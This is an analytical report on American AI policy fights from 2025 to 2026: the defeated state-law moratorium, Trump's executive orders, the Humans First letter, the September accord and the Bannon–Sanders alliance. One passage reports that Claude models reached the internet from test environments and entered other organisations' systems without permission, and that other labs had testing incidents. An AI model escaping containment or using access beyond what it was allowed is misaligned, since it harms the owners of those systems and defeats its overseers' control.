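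Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m. She said Cruz's provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then signed on.

Supporters of the ban still hoped Trump would rescue it, while Davis urged Trump's team to stay out, against what he described as pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came. At about 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it.

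### Did Bannon kill the ban?

Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that he and Davis deserved all the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also said the two men's account was basically accurate. Van Beek's group opposed the ban, but the lobbyists had no obvious reason to flatter Bannon.

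The amendment needed 51 votes. Democrats supplied 47, and Hawley and Paul had declared their opposition before Monday, which made 49. Blackburn was the 50th and Collins the 51st. If the other votes held, Bannon's campaign could have decided the outcome only by persuading Blackburn or Collins, and nothing in Nguyen's account suggests that Collins was responding to *War Room*.

So the claim depends mostly on Blackburn. The timing fits Bannon's story, because she left the deal within hours of his call and he knew she had left before her colleagues did. But her spokesperson denied he had persuaded her. She had also opposed the moratorium for weeks before the compromise, so she was returning to her old position. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought her disagreement with Cruz over child safety finally derailed the provision. Both explanations can be true, since a senator with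 doubts about a deal may find it easier to leave when a large conservative audience promises to defend her.

Davis told Nguyen that in the phone campaign, "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with their senators. If every contact had gone to a Republican, each Republican senator would have received about 170, enough for an office to notice. But the number comes from Davis, and it doesn't show that any senator changed their vote.

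Trump's silence probably mattered more to the other Republicans, and Davis may have helped secure it. Trump may also have stayed quiet because Collins had already given the amendment its 51st vote and he didn't want to back the losing side.

Bannon also needed a coalition that he hadn't built. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of attorneys general had spent weeks giving senators respectable reasons to oppose the ban. Woolf lists union leaders, religious conservatives and left-wing senators such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders among the opponents. Child-safety advocates had made the issue hard enough for Republicans that Cruz had to offer an exemption. The evidence shows at most that Bannon and Davis helped to break a compromise that would otherwise have passed. Doing that in one day was a considerable achievement, but it depended on 47 Democrats.

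The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Once the amendment to remove the ban had 51 votes, a Republican who voted to keep the ban would have angered governors, parents' groups and *War Room* listeners without saving it. Cruz voted to delete the provision he had written. At least four Republicans opposed the ban while the result was still in doubt, but the vote doesn't show whether the other 48 who joined them also opposed it.

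### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. Before Thanksgiving, a House Republican leader suggested adding a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Congress passes that bill every year, so members have a strong reason to vote for it even if they dislike one provision. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked around the same time.

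The earlier coalition re-formed to oppose the ban. UnHerd (2025) named Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders among the opponents, together with Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill. Some populists also proposed their own federal legislation. Blackburn, for example, proposed a national rulebook but opposed removing state protections before federal rules were in place.

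Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, reports that he wanted developers to have "a central source of approval". Besides the litigation task force and the request for a federal bill, the order gave several agencies work to do:

- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and try to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
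- Other agencies had to look for discretionary grants that they could withhold for the same reason.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain how federal law might override state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The signed order was milder than the leaked draft. Bullock notes that the draft had attacked California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, and had dismissed catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The final order dropped both passages. It also said that the proposed federal bill should exempt child-safety laws, but that exemption didn't extend to the lawsuits or the grants.

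Bannon said that "after two humiliating face plants on must-pass legislation", the technology lobby was trying "an entirely unenforceable EO", according to AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states' rights*.

Bullock's legal analysis mostly supports him on the lawsuits. The order suggested arguing that state AI laws burden trade between states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives that argument unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. The main AI laws don't do that. Bullock also doubts that the FCC has any power over AI, because the agency's governing statute covers telecommunications.

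The threat to withhold grants could still influence states, so "entirely unenforceable" is too strong. More than $21 billion of broadband money was potentially at stake, and Bullock concludes that nobody knows whether the government could lawfully withhold it. A federal court had recently stopped the Transportation Department from attaching immigration conditions to its grants, but the broadband statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to challenge. Even a state that would eventually win in court might drop an AI bill to avoid waiting years for its money.

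### What the order has done to state laws

The Justice Department set up its task force with a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). The Commerce Department missed its March deadline and still hadn't published its list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) came out that spring.

The clearest test came in Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order named. The law required companies to take reasonable care that their systems didn't discriminate unlawfully in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences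 between groups while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it.

Colorado's legislature then repealed the provision on algorithmic discrimination. This is the closest the order has come to a victory, but the law already had powerful critics in Colorado, including the governor who had signed it, so the lawsuit may have hastened the repeal without being the main reason for it. The Justice Department also didn't use the interstate trade argument that the order had suggested, and Jenner & Block noted that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force.

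The FTC (2026) then proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the part in question. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026) that the statement amounted to "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

A case in Minnesota is more awkward for Trump's pro-family supporters. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to the state's ban on "nudify" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban, which closely resembles the laws those supporters want to protect. Bullock had warned that the order's promise about child safety wouldn't restrain the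 government's lawyers.

States have continued to regulate AI. In November 2026 New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer in Denver, told Stateline that he expected states to focus on narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, companion chatbots and children's safety. If he is right, federal pressure will have changed the subjects of state AI laws more than the number of them.

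### The 2026 bills

Only Congress can impose the kind of preemption that the tech right wants, and newer congressional proposals pair it with concessions. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, as long as the original ban on internet taxes lasted. In exchange, the largest developers would have to undergo audits twice a year.

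This ban is narrower than the one in 2025 and comes with federal duties, so "amnesty" describes it less well. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

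Obernolte then took out the part on frontier models and introduced it separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The requirements would vary with the developer's size.

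In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, but also make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have. Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

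After the November midterms, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Obernolte and Cruz would then negotiate from the minority.

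## The 2026 campaign for government approval of AI models

Preserving state laws does little to control the most powerful models, because no state can stop a company from building one elsewhere. Bannon and his allies have therefore also asked for federal control. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed it.

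To defeat the moratorium, Bannon only had to stop Congress from acting. A prohibition is much harder for Washington to carry out, because someone has to find out what the companies are building and make them stop. The Statement didn't specify who would do this or how anyone would measure scientific consensus. Seven months later, Bannon signed a more practical proposal.

### The Humans First letter

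On 18 May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter through Humans First, the group associated with Joe Allen. The signatories, who included Bannon, Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level".

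The signatories compare AI to nuclear systems and aviation, where companies need official approval before they operate a reactor or carry passengers in a new type of aircraft. They want "the same seriousness and care" for AI systems that can, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also accuse "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public.

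The analogy with aircraft is a good reply to people who think prior approval is un-American, since Americans already accept it where an accident would kill people who never agreed to the risk. But it is a weaker guide to what inspectors of AI models would do. Engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail and can test for those failures, while users can apply a general-purpose model to tasks its makers never tried. Approval of a model would therefore depend more on the judgement of the particular officials in charge.

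The letter's demand is also narrower than the Statement's. If only deployment needs government approval, a company may build any model, including a superintelligence, as long as it doesn't release it. But someone who fears that a system could escape its makers' control should worry about training and testing too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. It isn't obvious that a rule about deployment would have prevented any of these.

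Asking the federal government to approve models is compatible with defending state laws, since both can operate side by side. But it makes a bargain easier, because members of Congress who want to preempt state laws can offer federal safety rules in exchange. Ted Cruz's Senate draft, which includes a power to block unsafe models, does roughly that.

### The postponed order

When the letter appeared, officials had already spent weeks negotiating an executive order on the same subject. They were responding to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives about the risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another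 one*).

The draft order would have allowed, but not required, companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they were in favour.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, but he called off the signing when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a last-minute lobbying effort by David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but on 21 May he phoned Trump and told him that voluntary vetting could become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls.

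Trump postponed an order for voluntary testing of AI models three days after 60 allies had asked him to make testing compulsory. He did so because, he told reporters, the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that.

### The June order

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30, which Politico called the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that companies don't have to share information about their latest models.

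The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet published with the order, states that nothing in the order authorises any mandatory "licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This explicitly refuses what Humans First had asked for. In a social media post the same day, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would chill free speech and innovation.

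The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised the order. Yusuf Mahmood, its director of AI policy, wanted "complete AI dominance" for America. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026), he welcomed the chance for national security agencies to test powerful models "in a voluntary and timely manner", but said they still had to build the expertise. Mahmood is not an accelerationist, and his institute lists human dignity among its principles for AI. His praise is good evidence that the demand for compulsory approval divides Trump's supporters even outside the technology industry.

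Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried about the discretion it gives officials. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify for scrutiny. Londoño told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" this discretion against companies the government is clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. This worry applies much more strongly to the Humans First proposal.

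He had some reason to worry. According to Kahn, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government didn't scrutinize it as closely when OpenAI widened access. This informal control over one model was the closest the administration came to government approval, and it had no published rules. A law that set standards and let companies appeal would be an improvement, but the letter doesn't mention either.

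### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems.
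- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Because the accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, it addresses some dangers that the Humans First letter leaves out. But it doesn't require officials to approve anything, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

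Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is awkward for anyone who signed the 2025 Statement, because a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI in the government's new terms.

### How much the letter achieved

Humans First asked for mandatory government testing, after which the government would approve or refuse a model. The June order provides for government testing if the company agrees. Under the accord, companies promise outside audits, but compliance is voluntary. Neither the order nor the accord gives the government power to refuse a model.

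These accounts don't show that the letter caused even this limited change in policy. The May draft predated the letter, and both Kahn and O'Brien trace it to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had already suggested licensing in the week before the letter, through a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, saying that Trump was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", a phrase repeated in the June fact sheet.

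Trump could have dropped the order altogether after 21 May, and pressure from his own supporters, including the letter, may have helped to revive it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, and the security problem that had prompted it hadn't gone away. The terms also moved away from what the letter asked for. In this case the tech right had more influence over Trump than *War Room* did, as it had in the December 2025 order against state laws. Bannon's side does better when it only has to help block something in Congress, as the 99–1 vote shows.

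### Bannon and Sanders

Bannon was more successful at finding allies on the left. In April 2026 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was already joking about "the Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). On 15 September the institute put Bernie Sanders and Bannon on stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

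The line-up of speakers was unusually mixed. Axios listed the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was also due to speak. The timing helped, because several AI company leaders had endorsed a slowdown the previous weekend. Bannon said the "Oligarchs" had been forced to admit they had lied about the dangers.

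Sanders, like Bannon, uses the word "oligarchs". When he floated a ban on superintelligence earlier that month, he objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. At the Assembly he called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Both men also want to stop the development of superintelligence and think AI companies have too much influence in Washington.

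Sanders and Bannon disagree about who should act. Curi reports that Sanders planned to introduce his ban the following week with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Bannon wants executive action. According to Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, Casar wants Congress to limit concentrated power and fund regulators to enforce the limits, while Bannon wants a president to use power directly against the industry.

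Bannon's approach depends on Trump, who refused compulsory approval in June and settled for self-policing two weeks after the Assembly. An executive order can create a licensing system only if an existing law allows it, and the next president could cancel the order. Sanders's ban would have to pass Congress and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Sanders also needs Trump for the treaty he wants with China. He asked for the treaty in the same speech that called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". The treaty would be hard to combine with the chip cut-off Bannon wants, so a joint bill would probably have to leave China out.

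### Data centres

The alliance is closest on data centres, the buildings full of chips used to train and run AI. In March Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive congresswoman from New York, introduced a bill to ban their construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Bannon has publicly backed the proposal. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that if the country got AI wrong, "none of that other stuff is going to matter", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

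People who want federal rules see the bill as a way to make Congress write them, because companies couldn't expand in the United States until it did. The bill also appeals to voters who have never thought about superintelligence but don't want higher electricity bills or a construction site nearby. Bannon would have to explain how the ban fits with his wish to stay ahead of China, since it would immediately slow American companies.

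The alliance has achieved little in Congress. By early September the Senate bill had no co-sponsors, and the House version had the support of 14 Democrats. Opposition to data centres was much stronger outside Congress. Campaign advertisements criticising them had appeared in more than 70 House and Senate races since 2025. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had earlier promoted the industry but moved to pause or restrict some projects. Trump responded that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

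### The dispute over funding

Some defenders of the industry allege that groups like Humans First serve the AI safety movement's wealthy donors, who they say need conservatives to persuade a Republican government to regulate AI.

The Future of Life Institute has a large role. It organised both the Statement and the Assembly, and it polls Republican voters on AI. Much of its money comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network who is not a MAGA populist. There is less evidence about Humans First. Axios and Kahn both name it as the organiser of the May letter, but neither says who funds it, so their reports don't show whether safety donors financed the letter.

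Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, in effect replied to this charge when he told Kahn that Republicans want "common sense guardrails" when a technology harms their children and communities. By his account, the demand comes from voters. Bannon's record is also evidence against the strong form of the charge, that he and Allen oppose AI because they were paid to in 2026. Both were attacking transhumanism years before the letter.

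A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Donors may have influenced which policy the populists ask for and given them a larger audience. Compulsory testing before release is a standard proposal among AI safety groups, and a rather technocratic one for people who distrust experts and federal agencies. But outside groups are spending money on both sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the industry, spent roughly $8 million, according to Straight Arrow, to defeat Alex Bores, an advocate of AI safety who lost his New York congressional primary.

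### What MAGA voters think

Kleinman's reply depends on what Republican voters want. His institute published a poll on 22 May in which 79% of Republicans favoured government testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured giving the government power to block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group paid for the poll, and the wording of the second question makes agreement likely, because few people would let a company release something they have just heard described as a threat to national security.

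CNBC's October poll looks worse for Bannon. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. That is about two to one against the kind of halt that Bannon and Sanders want. But the more popular answer assumes that Congress will regulate AI. A voter who wants the government to approve every frontier model before release, as Humans First does, could have picked it, so the poll provides very little evidence about support for the letter.

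On data centres MAGA supporters lean Bannon's way, though less than other Americans do. Two polls give similar results:

| Group | Poll | Support one nearby | Oppose one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA supporters | CNBC, October 2026 | 29% | 40% |
| All voters | CNBC, October 2026 | 13% | 63% |
| Strongest MAGA supporters | UMass, September 2026 | 25% | 42% |
| All Republicans | UMass, September 2026 | 18% | 52% |
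| All Americans | UMass, September 2026 | 11% | 65% |

CNBC asked about a data centre within 10 miles of the respondent's home, while UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked about one in the local community. Bannon is right that opposition to data centres crosses party lines, but in both polls the people most attached to Trump's movement, to which Bannon belongs, were the most willing to have one nearby. Opponents in the UMass poll gave reasons such as the use of natural resources, local disruption, utility bills and a general distrust of AI. Someone who opposes a data centre for the first three reasons may not object to the same building in another state.

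### The midterms

Republicans lost badly in November. Democrats will have more than 250 of the 435 House seats, up from the 215 they won in 2024, according to *Republicans reel from staggering losses in return to Capitol Hill* (Bullis and Green, 2026). Newsweek found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI "boosters", which seems to suggest that voters rejected the tech right.

The figure means little without the share of boosters among all the House Republicans who stood for re-election. Thirteen out of 15 is 87%. If 87% of those who stood were boosters, then boosters lost at the same rate as other Republicans. If the share was 60%, chance alone would have put about nine boosters among the 15, so 13 would need explaining. If it was 95%, slightly fewer boosters lost than chance would predict. A high share is quite likely, since light regulation was the policy of a Republican president.

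Even a real difference between the results of AI boosters and sceptics wouldn't show that anyone lost a seat because of AI. Boosters might have been more common in competitive districts, where Republicans lose first in any bad year. A better test would compare boosters and sceptics in districts that had voted similarly in 2024.

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and should write the September accord into law before 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). That would turn the companies' promises of outside audits and board oversight into legal duties. Companies would still not need the government's approval to release a model unless Congress added that requirement.
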